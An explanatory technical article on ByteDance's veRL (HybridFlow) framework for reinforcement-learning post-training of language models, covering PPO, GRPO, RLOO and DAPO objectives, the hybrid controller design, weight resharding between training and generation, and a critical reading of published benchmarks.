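# veRL (HybridFlow), ByteDance's open-source framework for reinforcement learning of language models

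## The training loop and the algorithms that veRL runs

veRL is an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning after their pretraining. The Seed team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, started it as the public version of HybridFlow, a system that researchers from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong described in a 2024 paper. EuroSys 2025, a computer systems conference, accepted that paper in August 2024. The name is short for Volcano Engine Reinforcement Learning (Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business), and the project itself now writes it "verl". In January 2026 the code moved to a community organisation called verl-project, and in November 2026 the current release on veRL's package page was version 0.9.1. The licence, given in veRL's documentation, is Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use.

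Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in existing text. In RL post-training, the model generates its own answers, called rollouts, and a reward function scores them. The training code then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The training loop therefore alternates between generating text and training on it.

### One iteration of PPO

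Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the oldest algorithm still in wide use for reinforcement learning of language models. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu et al., 2024) divides each PPO iteration into generation, preparation and learning. An iteration typically involves four models.

The actor, which is the model being trained, receives a batch of prompts and generates an answer to each, one token at a time. Three other models then process the finished answers, each in a single forward pass. The critic predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. The reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, computes the probability it would have given each token, which shows how far the actor has drifted. The reward model scores the answer. The training code uses these numbers to compute an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the result was than the critic predicted.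 It then updates the actor and the critic, and the loop repeats with a new batch of prompts.

veRL accepts either a model or a short program as the scorer. The program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run generated code against tests.

The four models need very different amounts of GPU memory. The reference and reward models only run forward, so they need memory for their weights and little else. The actor and the critic also need memory for a gradient for every weight and for the optimiser's state. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages per weight. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take 14 GB at two bytes each, and training the model takes several times that. While generating text, the actor also needs a cache of intermediate results for all the tokens it has already written.

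Generation and training also have different hardware bottlenecks. During training the answer already exists, so a GPU can process all of the answer's tokens at once, and arithmetic speed is the limit. During generation each token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for every new token. It does little arithmetic with them each time, so memory speed is the limit. In Sheng and colleagues' system, the actor's generation and training together took 58.9% of the total time. Splitting the actor over GPUs in a way that suits training wastes capacity in generation, and HybridFlow's design starts from that conflict.

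### The clipped objective

Generating answers is expensive, so the trainer usually makes several updates from one batch of them. From the second update on, the model in training is no longer quite the model that wrote the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated updates on the same data often change the model destructively, and they proposed to maximise this instead:

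$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],\qquad r_t=\frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

The actor's current weights are $\theta$, and the weights that generated the answers are $\theta_{\text{old}}$. The probability that the actor with weights $\theta$ gives to the token at position $t$, given the prompt and the preceding tokens, is $p_t(\theta)$, so $r_t$ is the factor by which this probability has changed since generation. $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage. The clip function moves any value of $r_t$ outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ to the nearer end, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the tokens in the batch.

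With $\epsilon=0.2$, the objective for a token with a positive advantage grows as the token's probability rises, until it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and is flat after that. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective grows as the probability falls, until it reaches 0.8 times its old value. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the gradient when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. For example, if a token with advantage −1 has become 1.5 times as likely, the unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped term, whose gradient lowers the token's probability.

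Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using policy networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, clipping at 0.1 averaged 0.76, clipping at 0.3 averaged 0.70, and training without clipping averaged −0.39. veRL's default clip range is still 0.2, for models with billions of weights. veRL also adds a cap that the 2017 formula lacks. For a token with a negative advantage, the loss stops growing once the ratio passes 3, so one token whose probability has jumped cannot dominate an update.

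The advantage itself comes from the critic, through a formula known as generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction of the reward still to come after $s_t$, the text before token $t$, and $R_t$ is the reward at token $t$, often zero everywhere except at the last token. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda=0$, the estimate uses only the reward at token $t$ and the critic's predictions before and after that token. At $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, it is the total reward from token $t$ onward minus $V(s_t)$. veRL then rescales the advantages over the whole batch to mean zero and unit variance.

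### Doing without the critic

A critic is a second large model to train, with its own gradients and optimiser state. It is used here only to supply a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward to expect on a prompt. It takes fewer resources to sample several responses to the same prompt from the actor and use their average reward as the baseline.

GRPO, group relative policy optimization, does this. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. For each prompt the actor writes a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage:

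$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the actor answers a prompt four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. There are two common standard deviations, and veRL's code calls PyTorch's `torch.std`, which by default is the sample version that divides by $G-1$; here it equals 0.5. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.5 and the three wrong ones −0.5 each. (The version that divides by $G$ would give about +1.73 and −0.58. The gap shrinks as groups grow and is about 3% at sixteen answers.)

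RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each answer with the average of the others. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to learning from human feedback, crediting the estimator to a 2019 paper by Kool and colleagues. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) writes the advantage out as

$$\hat{A}_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

In the example, the right answer's advantage is +1 because the other three answers have an average reward of 0. Each wrong answer's advantage is −1/3 because the other three include one success and average 1/3. Leaving an answer out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

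GRPO and RLOO are similar, even though GRPO includes an answer's own reward in the mean it subtracts and RLOO doesn't. RLOO's advantage equals $\frac{G}{G-1}(R_i-\mathrm{mean})$, which is also how veRL's code computes it. Apart from the constant factor, the only difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes only the scale within a group. With one right answer and three wrong ones, the right answer's advantage is three times the size of each wrong one's under both formulas.

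GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much weight groups get relative to each other. If one of sixteen answers is correct, that answer gets an advantage of +3.75 under GRPO and +1 under RLOO. If eight are correct, each correct answer gets about +0.97 under GRPO and +0.53 under RLOO. GRPO therefore puts roughly twice as much relative weight as RLOO on a prompt that the actor almost always fails and, by symmetry, on one that it almost always solves.

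REINFORCE++ takes its scale from the entire batch. In veRL's implementation each token first gets the discounted sum of the rewards from its position onwards, and the code then standardises that return over all answer tokens in the batch:

$$G_t=\sum_{s\ge t}\gamma^{\,s-t}R_s,\qquad \hat{A}_t=\frac{G_t-\mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}$$

The result no longer depends only on the four answers. If the batch has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, then with $\gamma=1$ the right answer gets +1 and every wrong one gets −1, however hard the prompt was. This lets the method work with a single answer per prompt. veRL also has a variant that subtracts the group's mean and then standardises over the batch, which restores the comparison between answers to the same prompt.

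### DAPO

GRPO became popular after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning models, and other groups then had trouble getting the same results. Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, report one such attempt, by ByteDance Seed with Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, with plain GRPO in veRL and reached 30% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base. Yu and colleagues' remedy, decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization, keeps GRPO's advantages and changes most of what surrounds them. GRPO maximises

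$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big[\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

averaged over prompts, where $n_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, $r_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio for its $t$-th token, and the last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises divergence of the actor $\pi_\theta$ from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. DAPO maximises

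$$\frac{1}{\sum_i n_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\hat{A}_i\big)$$

and uses only prompts that the actor has answered correctly at least once and wrongly at least once.

Yu and colleagues removed the penalty term because they expect a model to move far from its starting point as it learns long chains of reasoning, and they see no need to restrict that movement.

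The clipping interval is now asymmetric, with $\epsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2$ and $\epsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$. Yu and colleagues had seen the actor's entropy collapse early in training: its probabilities concentrated on a few continuations, and answers to the same prompt came out nearly identical. They attributed this to the old upper bound of 0.2, which restricts rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with probability 0.9 would reach the bound only at 1.08, which is impossible, whereas a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes. The new bound raises that limit to 0.0128, and the difference compounds. Ten rounds at the limit multiply a rare token's probability by about 6 under the old bound and by about 12 under the new one. They left the lower bound unchanged because widening it would let training push tokens' probabilities towards zero.

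DAPO's dynamic sampling discards prompts that provide no training signal and keeps sampling until the batch is full. If all sixteen answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group's mean and every advantage is zero. As the actor improves, it answers more prompts correctly all sixteen times, so without dynamic sampling the useful part of each batch would shrink.

The token-level loss replaces GRPO's $\frac{1}{G}\sum\frac{1}{n_i}$ with a single division by the total number of tokens. Consider two answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. GRPO averages within each answer first, so each answer counts for half of the loss. A token in the short answer has a weight of 1/200 and a token in the long one 1/2,000. Under DAPO every token has a weight of 1/1,100, so the long answer makes up 91% of the loss. Yu and colleagues made this change because the actor learned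 too little from good reasoning in long answers, and repetitive gibberish in them drew too weak a penalty, which made entropy and length grow unhealthily. The drawback is that a few very long answers can now have a large influence on an update.

Training usually penalizes answers that hit the length limit as failures, even when their reasoning is sound but unfinished. Yu and colleagues first tried leaving truncated answers out of the loss, then added a graded penalty. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then grows linearly to −1 at the hard limit of 20,480. The basic reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens receives 0.5 in total.

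A language model rewrote the training problems so that all 17,000 or so have whole-number answers, which a program can easily check. For example, the original answer to one problem was $11-2\sqrt6$, which has the form $k-m\sqrt n$. The answer to the rewritten problem is $k+m+n$, or 19. Each training round generated sixteen answers to each of 512 prompts and used the resulting 8,192 answers to make sixteen updates.

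The published ablation, from March 2025, adds the changes one at a time:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024, average of 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + truncated answers left out of the loss | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping bound | 38 |
| + graded length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |
| DeepSeek's earlier result, same base model | 47 |

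I think the overall gain of 20 points is far too large to be luck. The gains in individual rows are less certain. AIME 2024 has thirty problems, so each one counts for 3.3 points, and several of the steps are smaller than that. Averaging 32 attempts removes most of the noise from sampling answers but none of the noise from training, and the table includes no repeated runs. The order of the changes also matters. Dynamic sampling was added last, and some of its 8-point gain may depend on the changes already in place. The token-level loss added only one point, and Yu and colleagues justify it mainly by saying that it made training more stable.

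*DAPO* also emphasizes that its method needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. Step counts are not a fair measure of compute, because each DAPO step generates extra answers to make up for discarded prompts. *DAPO* reports that this hardly changed the total time, since in a synchronous system the whole batch waits for its longest answers anyway. The paper later appeared as a poster at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It did not settle the case against using a critic. In April 2025 the veRL project announced VAPO, which extends PPO, keeps the critic, and scored 60.4% on the same test with a Qwen 32B base model.

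### Choosing an algorithm in veRL

The algorithms that veRL runs share one training loop and differ in a few formulas, which the user picks in a configuration file. HybridFlow's hybrid controller design lets a single process direct the whole loop.

The setting `algorithm.adv_estimator` selects the advantage formula: `gae` (the default, which needs a critic), `grpo`, `rloo`, `reinforce_plus_plus` and others. Researchers can also register their own formulas under new names. A separate setting, `rollout.n`, controls the number of answers per prompt and defaults to 1. If a user switches to GRPO without changing `rollout.n`, each group has only one answer. The code then sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so training uses raw rewards with no baseline, and no error or warning appears.

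The setting `loss_agg_mode` determines how per-token losses are combined into one number. `seq-mean-token-mean` is GRPO's original method, which averages within each answer and then across answers, and `token-mean` is DAPO's. According to veRL's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* guide, `token-mean` is the default, and all the GRPO example scripts use it because the original method may be unstable with long reasoning. GRPO in veRL therefore usually differs from the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath*, and the objectives optimised in two papers may differ even if both list GRPO in veRL as their method.

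veRL's PPO guide describes two ways to penalize the actor for drifting from the reference model, either in the reward or in the loss. For the reward, the code subtracts a multiple of $\log\pi_{\text{old}}-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from each token's score, where the two terms are the log-probabilities that the actor and the reference model give that token. The penalty then affects the actor through the advantages. In the loss, the penalty affects the actor's gradient directly. GRPO uses the loss, and the user has to turn on `use_kl_loss` because it is off by default.

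Users can also choose how to estimate the divergence. The plain log difference, `k1`, can be negative for a single token, while `k3` cannot. For a token that the actor gives probability 0.25 and the reference model 0.5, `k1` is −0.69 and `k3` is 0.31. Both estimates equal the true divergence on average, but according to a comment in veRL's code, their gradients do not match the true gradient even on average. A variant called `k3+` keeps the value of `k3` but takes a correct gradient from a third estimator. How much this matters in practice is unclear, and many users no longer need to choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that much of the code for training reasoning models now turns the penalty off.

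Put together, the settings look like this:

| Algorithm | `adv_estimator` | `loss_agg_mode` | Penalty for drift | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | `gae` | `token-mean` | in the reward or the loss | trains a critic |
| GRPO, original | `grpo` | `seq-mean-token-mean` | in the loss | `rollout.n` above 1 |
| Dr. GRPO | `grpo` | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | none | no division by the standard deviation |
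| DAPO | `grpo` | `token-mean` | none | clip bounds 0.2 and 0.28, dynamic sampling, length penalty |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, another 2025 paper, argues that GRPO's normalisation makes answers artificially long, especially wrong ones. Its correction, Dr. GRPO, divides the summed token losses by a constant, so an answer's length no longer affects the weight of its tokens.

Most of DAPO can be implemented through settings, but dynamic sampling changes the training loop because generation has to repeat until there are enough usable prompts. The project handles cases like this with recipes, one of which reproduces DAPO. A recipe is a folder with an optional workflow or baseline built on the library, and a small file that records which version of veRL it needs, since the main library keeps changing. The recipes have had their own repository, verl-recipe, since January 2026.

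Newer algorithms mostly change the clipped ratio. GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. CISPO, which veRL added in v0.7, clips the ratio but still lets every token contribute to the gradient.

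## How HybridFlow divides control and moves model weights

Each step of the PPO loop runs on many GPUs at once, so a training framework needs some process to assign and schedule their work. Sheng and colleagues compare two established ways to do this.

In a single-controller system, one process runs the whole algorithm and sends instructions to every GPU. The programmer writes an ordinary sequential script and can choose where each model runs and in what order. But a large language model can involve billions of operations, and sending them all from a central process takes too long. RLlib, an older reinforcement learning library built this way, handled networks of a few hundred megabytes at most.

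In a multi-controller system, every GPU has its own process, which runs a copy of the program and sends instructions only to that local GPU, so dispatch adds almost no overhead. Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large models, works this way. But no process tracks the whole system, and the models can only exchange data through matching send and receive instructions. The actor's program has to send its answers to the critic and the reward model, and each of their programs needs a receive instruction at exactly the right point. Anyone who changes the data one model takes in has to edit the code of every model connected to it. Chi Zhang's *HybridFlow Programming Guide* gives the example of a PPO loop written around FSDP, PyTorch's method of sharding a model over GPUs, which can't be reused by someone who wants to switch to Megatron-LM.

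HybridFlow uses a single controller to coordinate the models and multiple controllers within each one. The single controller is a central script that issues calls such as "generate answers to these prompts", and the processes that hold the model coordinate the individual operations among themselves. A PPO iteration needs about six such calls: one generation, three scoring passes and two updates. Sheng and colleagues therefore call the dispatch overhead negligible, although none of their experiments measures it separately. ByteDance Seed acknowledged in its release announcement, *Up to 20 times higher throughput!* (2024), that there may be some overhead compared with a pure multi-controller system.

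Sending data back and forth between the controller and the workers is a bigger concern than sending instructions. Chi Zhang lists the overhead of this transfer as the design's main disadvantage, and *DistFlow* (2025), a paper on a competing framework, argues that it limits cluster size.

### From the controller to the GPUs and back

HybridFlow wraps each model in a worker class, whose methods are the calls available to the controller. Wang Zhang, in *The Design of verl.single_controller*, follows one of them, `generate_sequences`, through the code as it stood in May 2025. The programmer marks the method with a decorator, a Python annotation:

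```python
@register(dispatch_mode=Dispatch.DP_COMPUTE_PROTO)
def generate_sequences(self, prompts):
    ...
```

The decorator attaches a label that specifies how to split the input among processes and merge their outputs. When training starts, the script creates a `ResourcePool`, which represents a set of GPUs, and a `WorkerGroup` that uses it. Ray, an open-source system for running Python programs across a cluster, launches one worker process per GPU. The worker group then adds a method to itself for each labelled method in the worker class, using the same name.

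From then on the script can call `generate_sequences` on the group as if it were a single local object. Suppose the group has eight GPUs and the batch has 1,024 prompts. A distribute function splits the batch into eight parts of 128, and Ray calls the method on each of the eight workers with its own part. A collect function joins their outputs into one batch of 1,024 answers and returns it to the script.

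Sheng and colleagues call such a pair of functions a transfer protocol and supply eight of them. The right one depends on how the model is spread over the GPUs. Data parallelism gives each of several copies of the model a different part of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across GPUs, and pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a consecutive run of layers. These methods can be combined. For example, eight GPUs may hold two copies of a model, with every layer split across four GPUs. `3D_PROTO` then splits the batch in two and sends each half to all four GPUs of one copy, because each GPU needs the full input to compute its share of a layer. All four produce the same output, so the collect function reads it from only one GPU per copy.

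In the paper's design, the answers bypass the controller. A call immediately returns a future, a placeholder for data that a worker has yet to produce. The controller passes the future to the critic, and each of the critic's GPUs fetches the part of the answers it needs directly from the actor's GPUs.

Tong's *verl Tutorial* shows that in the public code, by contrast, the controller by default waits for the workers and fetches their results before it continues. It gets futures only from methods that the programmer has marked with `blocking=False`. This fits Chi Zhang's advice to keep the controller off the cluster's head node because the controller uses so much memory.

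Resource pools also determine placement. Models in the same pool are colocated, meaning they share GPU memory and run one at a time. Models in different pools can run at the same time unless one is waiting for another's output.

### Changing the algorithm

With the distributed work hidden inside the calls, the control script stays short. The following pseudocode, adapted from Sheng and colleagues' example, covers three algorithms:

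```python
for prompts, text in data:
    batch  = actor.generate(prompts)
    batch += actor.generate(prompts, sample=False)  # ReMax only
    batch += critic.values(batch)                   # not in ReMax
    batch += reference.log_probs(batch)
    batch += reward.score(batch)
    batch += cost.score(batch)                      # Safe-RLHF only
    batch += advantages(batch, algorithm)
    batch += actor.pretraining_loss(text)           # Safe-RLHF only
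    critic.update(batch)                            # not in ReMax
    actor.update(batch, algorithm)
```

ReMax drops the critic. Its baseline is the reward for one extra answer per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable token. Safe-RLHF adds a cost model, which scores answers for safety, and a loss on ordinary pretraining text. In Sheng and colleagues' version, PPO takes eight lines of code and Safe-RLHF takes five more. The cost model reuses the reward model's class.

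These counts exclude the formulas. A new algorithm may still need its own advantage calculation and loss function, but developers can write those without changing any communication code.

### Moving the actor's weights between training and generation

On eight GPUs, training might split a 7-billion-parameter actor across all eight, while generation runs faster with four copies, each split across two. The weights therefore need rearranging, or resharding, in every iteration. This can be slow. A 70-billion-parameter actor has 140 GB of weights, and Sheng and colleagues cite a case where moving them between separate sets of GPUs took up to 36.4% of an iteration's time.

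HybridFlow's 3D-HybridEngine component runs training and generation on the same GPUs and tries to reuse the weights already there. Sheng and colleagues explain it with an eight-GPU example. Training uses the grouping 1-4-2, which stands for one pipeline stage, four tensor shards and two copies of the model. GPUs 1 to 4 each hold a quarter of one copy, and GPUs 5 to 8 each hold a quarter of the other. Generation uses the grouping 1-2-2-2, in which each training copy becomes two generation copies with two tensor shards each, so every GPU now needs half the model.

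Call the quarters A, B, C and D. The outcome depends on which GPUs form a generation copy together:

| GPU | Holds in training | Needs for generation, plain grouping | Needs for generation, HybridFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and B | A and B |
| 2 | B | C and D | A and B |
| 3 | C | A and B | C and D |
| 4 | D | C and D | C and D |

During training, GPUs 1 to 4 hold quarters A, B, C and D of the model's weights, and GPUs 5 to 8 repeat the pattern. For generation, two GPUs form a full copy of the model, with A and B on one and C and D on the other. The plain method pairs neighbours, such as GPUs 1 and 2. GPU 2 then needs C and D to generate, but must also keep B for the next round of training. GPU 3 has the same problem with C. HybridFlow pairs GPU 1 with GPU 3 and GPU 2 with GPU 4, so the quarter each GPU already holds is part of the half it needs. GPUs 1 and 2 exchange copies of A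 and B, while GPUs 3 and 4 exchange copies of C and D.

Sheng and colleagues derive general formulas for the overhead. In these formulas, $M$ is the size of the model, $p$, $t$ and $d$ are the numbers of pipeline stages, tensor shards and copies in training, and $p_g$ and $t_g$ are the numbers of pipeline stages and tensor shards in generation. The table applies the formulas to the example and gives the results in gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model in BF16, a two-byte number format ($M$ = 14 GB). DeepSpeed-Chat is Microsoft's framework for the same kind of training.

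| Per GPU | DeepSpeed-Chat | Plain grouping | HybridFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, formula | $\frac{tpd-1}{tpd}M$ | $\frac{tp-1}{tp}M$ | $\frac{tp-t_gp_g}{t_gp_g\,tp}M$ |
| Traffic, example | 7/8 of $M$, 12.25 GB | 3/4 of $M$, 10.5 GB | 1/4 of $M$, 3.5 GB |
| Peak memory for weights | $M$, 14 GB | $M$, 14 GB | 1/2 of $M$, 7 GB |
| Redundant weights | 1/8 of $M$, 1.75 GB | 1/4 of $M$, 3.5 GB | none |

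DeepSpeed-Chat spreads the training weights over all eight GPUs, so each GPU starts with one eighth of the weights and receives the other seven eighths. Under the plain grouping, each GPU collects the three quarters of the weights it lacks, then discards what it doesn't need. HybridFlow's formula equals $\frac{M}{t_gp_g}-\frac{M}{tp}$, the share a GPU needs for generation minus the share it already has.

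Regrouping accounts for only part of the saving in traffic. Under the plain grouping, GPUs 1 and 4 each lack one quarter of the model that they need, and GPUs 2 and 3 each lack two. Sending only the missing quarters would move an average of 3/8 of the model, or 5.25 GB, per GPU, which is half of what the plain method moves. Regrouping lowers that to 3.5 GB and removes the redundant weights.

Sheng and colleagues found that the 3D-HybridEngine cut the time to switch between training and generation by an average of 55.2%, or 11.7 seconds. The largest cut was 89.1%, or 78.2 seconds, on a 70-billion-parameter model, which implies a fall from about 88 seconds to just under 10. That cut was measured against OpenRLHF, an open-source framework that at the time kept two copies of the actor on separate GPUs and had to send the weights from one to the other.

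Another experiment tested whether training and generation need different splits. On 16 GPUs, with training fixed at eight tensor shards, Sheng and colleagues varied the number of shards in generation. Compared with eight shards, two cut generation time by 60.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and four cut it by 36.4% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Using even fewer shards brought no further gain. They attribute this to the larger key-value (KV) cache, which stores data for earlier tokens, that each GPU then has to hold. The experiment is good evidence for the design because it compares HybridFlow only with itself, so differences between codebases don't affect the result.

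### Searching for a placement

The four models of PPO can share GPUs in 15 different ways, from all together to all apart. HybridFlow's placement search goes through them before training starts. For each grouping it works out the fewest GPUs on which the models fit in memory, then tries every feasible division of the cluster. A simulator estimates how fast each model would run under different kinds of parallelism and keeps the best. The predicted time for an iteration is

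$$T=\sum_{i}\ \max_{g}\ \sum_{l\in g}\tau(l,i)$$

where $\tau(l,i)$ is the time that model $l$ needs in stage $i$ (generation, preparation or learning) and $g$ runs over the groups of colocated models. Times add up within a group because its models take turns, and the slowest group determines the length of the stage. The search took at most half an hour on the settings tested.

A made-up example shows why the size of the cluster matters. Suppose the actor's update takes 60 seconds on half the GPUs and the critic's takes 40. If they run at the same time, each on its own half, the stage takes 60 seconds. If they take turns on the whole cluster and doubling the GPUs halves the time of each update, the stage takes 30 + 20 = 50 seconds. If doubling the GPUs shortens each update by only a quarter, taking turns takes 45 + 30 = 75 seconds, so using separate halves is faster.

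Sheng and colleagues found this pattern when they ran PPO under several placements. From 16 to 64 GPUs, colocating all models was fastest. With 34-billion-parameter models on 96 or 128 GPUs, it was faster to put the actor and reference model on one half of the GPUs and the critic and reward model on the other. With 13-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, giving each model its own GPUs was fastest, with 64 for the actor, 32 for the critic and 16 for each of the others. The batch stayed at 1,024 prompts throughout, so on a large cluster each copy of a model had little to compute relative to the communication it needed.

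The best placement also depends on the sizes of the models. When the actor and reference models had 13 billion parameters each and the critic and reward models had 70 billion each, the best plan for 128 GPUs put the critic alone on 64 and the other three models on the rest. None of the fixed layouts in the comparison divided the models this way.

### The published speedups

The main benchmark ran on up to 128 NVIDIA A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, in 16 machines. (ByteDance Seed's announcement gives the cluster as 16 GPUs, which seems to confuse machines with GPUs.) Sheng and colleagues trained Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and measured throughput, the number of prompt and answer tokens processed per second, over five iterations after ten of warm-up. NeMo-Aligner, the third framework in the comparison, came from NVIDIA. For PPO the speedups were:

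| Baseline | Version | Mean speedup | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | 0.14.0 | 3.67× | 7.84× |
| OpenRLHF | 0.2.5 | 3.25× | 5.93× |
| NeMo-Aligner | 0.2.0 | 12.52× | 20.57× |

The paper reports speedups of 1.53× to 20.57×. The smallest was over OpenRLHF, when training a 7-billion-parameter model with ReMax on 128 GPUs. The speedup was generally largest for big models, averaging 9.64× at 70 billion parameters. HybridFlow also scaled decently, with the largest clusters reaching 66.8% of the throughput that perfect scaling from the smallest would have given.

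The largest speedup, 20.57× over NeMo-Aligner, reflects NeMo-Aligner's slowness more than HybridFlow's design. The tested version had no KV cache in its generation engine, so it repeated work for every new token, and generation took up to 81.2% of its iteration time. Slow generation doesn't explain the whole gap, though. If generation never took more than 81.2%, the rest of NeMo-Aligner's iteration in the 20.57× case still took at least 3.9 times as long as HybridFlow's entire iteration. Sheng and colleagues don't explain this remainder. The average speedups over DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF better indicate how much the design helped in 2024.

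These are still the developers' measurements of their own system, and outsiders can't easily judge how well the baselines were tuned. The workload was also unusually regular, with exactly 1,024 tokens in every prompt and every answer. Sheng and colleagues fixed the lengths to be fair, because some baselines might lack continuous batching, which lets a new answer start as soon as another finishes. With varied lengths, HybridFlow's lead over baselines without it might well have been larger.

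Fixed answer lengths also remove the wait for a batch's longest answers, a major source of delay in training reasoning models. Longer answers reduce the benefit of fast resharding, because moving the weights takes the same time regardless of answer length and so becomes a smaller part of each iteration. The benchmark therefore can't predict speedups for a run like DAPO's, with its limit of 20,480 tokens. The baselines have also changed since 2024.

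### What remains in the public code

veRL has kept this division of control. Its account of version 0.7, from January 2026, describes a single controller between models and multiple controllers inside them, and verl's *Engine Workers*, updated that April, still uses `@register`. The transfer protocols have become more general. According to veRL's release notes, since version 0.6.0 the code can use the model's actual layout to determine how to split and merge data, because writing a separate protocol for every kind of parallelism did not scale.

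It is less clear how much of the 3D-HybridEngine remains. veRL's documentation still advertised it in October 2026, but the code that moves weights has changed a great deal. Version 0.6.0 deprecated the "sharding managers", the modules that had handled resharding, and the developers have since removed them. *Engine Workers* describes a simpler procedure for colocated training, in which the training engine exports the weights one tensor at a time and passes them to the generation engine. According to veRL's March 2026 release notes for v0.7.1, the vLLM generation engine now runs its model in a separate process. It receives weights through CUDA IPC, which vLLM (2026) describes as a transfer through shared memory on the same device.

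*Engine Workers* doesn't mention regrouping GPUs in the way the paper describes. If the training engine assembles each full tensor before passing it on, the traffic per GPU is closer to the 7/8 or 3/4 of the model in the table above than to HybridFlow's 1/4. Peak memory can still be low, since only a few full tensors need to exist at once. The paper's figures for traffic and transition time therefore may not apply to current veRL.

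The automatic placement search appears to be missing from veRL. The paper reports 1,900 lines of code for it, but in an early *Split Placement Example* in the repository, users assign models to GPUs by hand. The example is described there as a "naive implementation", with a complete version of flexible placement promised soon. Users also have to edit the worker code and the training loop to update the actor and the critic in parallel, although the paper says new placements require no changes to the algorithm's code. Neither the highlights of veRL 0.8.0, from June 2026, nor the documentation index from October 2026 lists a search. Tong shows that, by default, all models go into one pool that covers the whole cluster.

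HybridFlow's search would have fewer placements to compare today. PPO's four models allow 15 placements, but GRPO with a program as its reward function has only the actor and the reference model, which allow two. DAPO has only the actor. The remaining choice is whether the actor's training and generation should share GPUs, and HybridFlow's search did not include the option of separating them.

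## Engines, agents and asynchronous training

veRL leaves most of the heavy computation to other software. A training backend computes gradients and updates the weights, and a generation backend writes the answers. Users choose both in the configuration file, for example with `actor.strategy=fsdp2` and `rollout.name=vllm`.

### Choosing the engines

veRL's account of version 0.7 compares three training backends. VeOmni is ByteDance's own training library.

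| Backend | Ways to spread the work | Speed | Models it can train | Wait for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSDP | sharded weights, sequence parallelism | medium, low for mixture-of-experts | all transformers | none |
| Megatron-LM | data, tensor, pipeline, expert and context parallelism | high | a fixed list | a few weeks to a month |
| VeOmni | sharded weights, sequence and expert parallelism | medium | a fixed list | about a week |

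Sequence and context parallelism split one long text across GPUs. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs. FSDP can't do this in veRL, so it is slow for these models.

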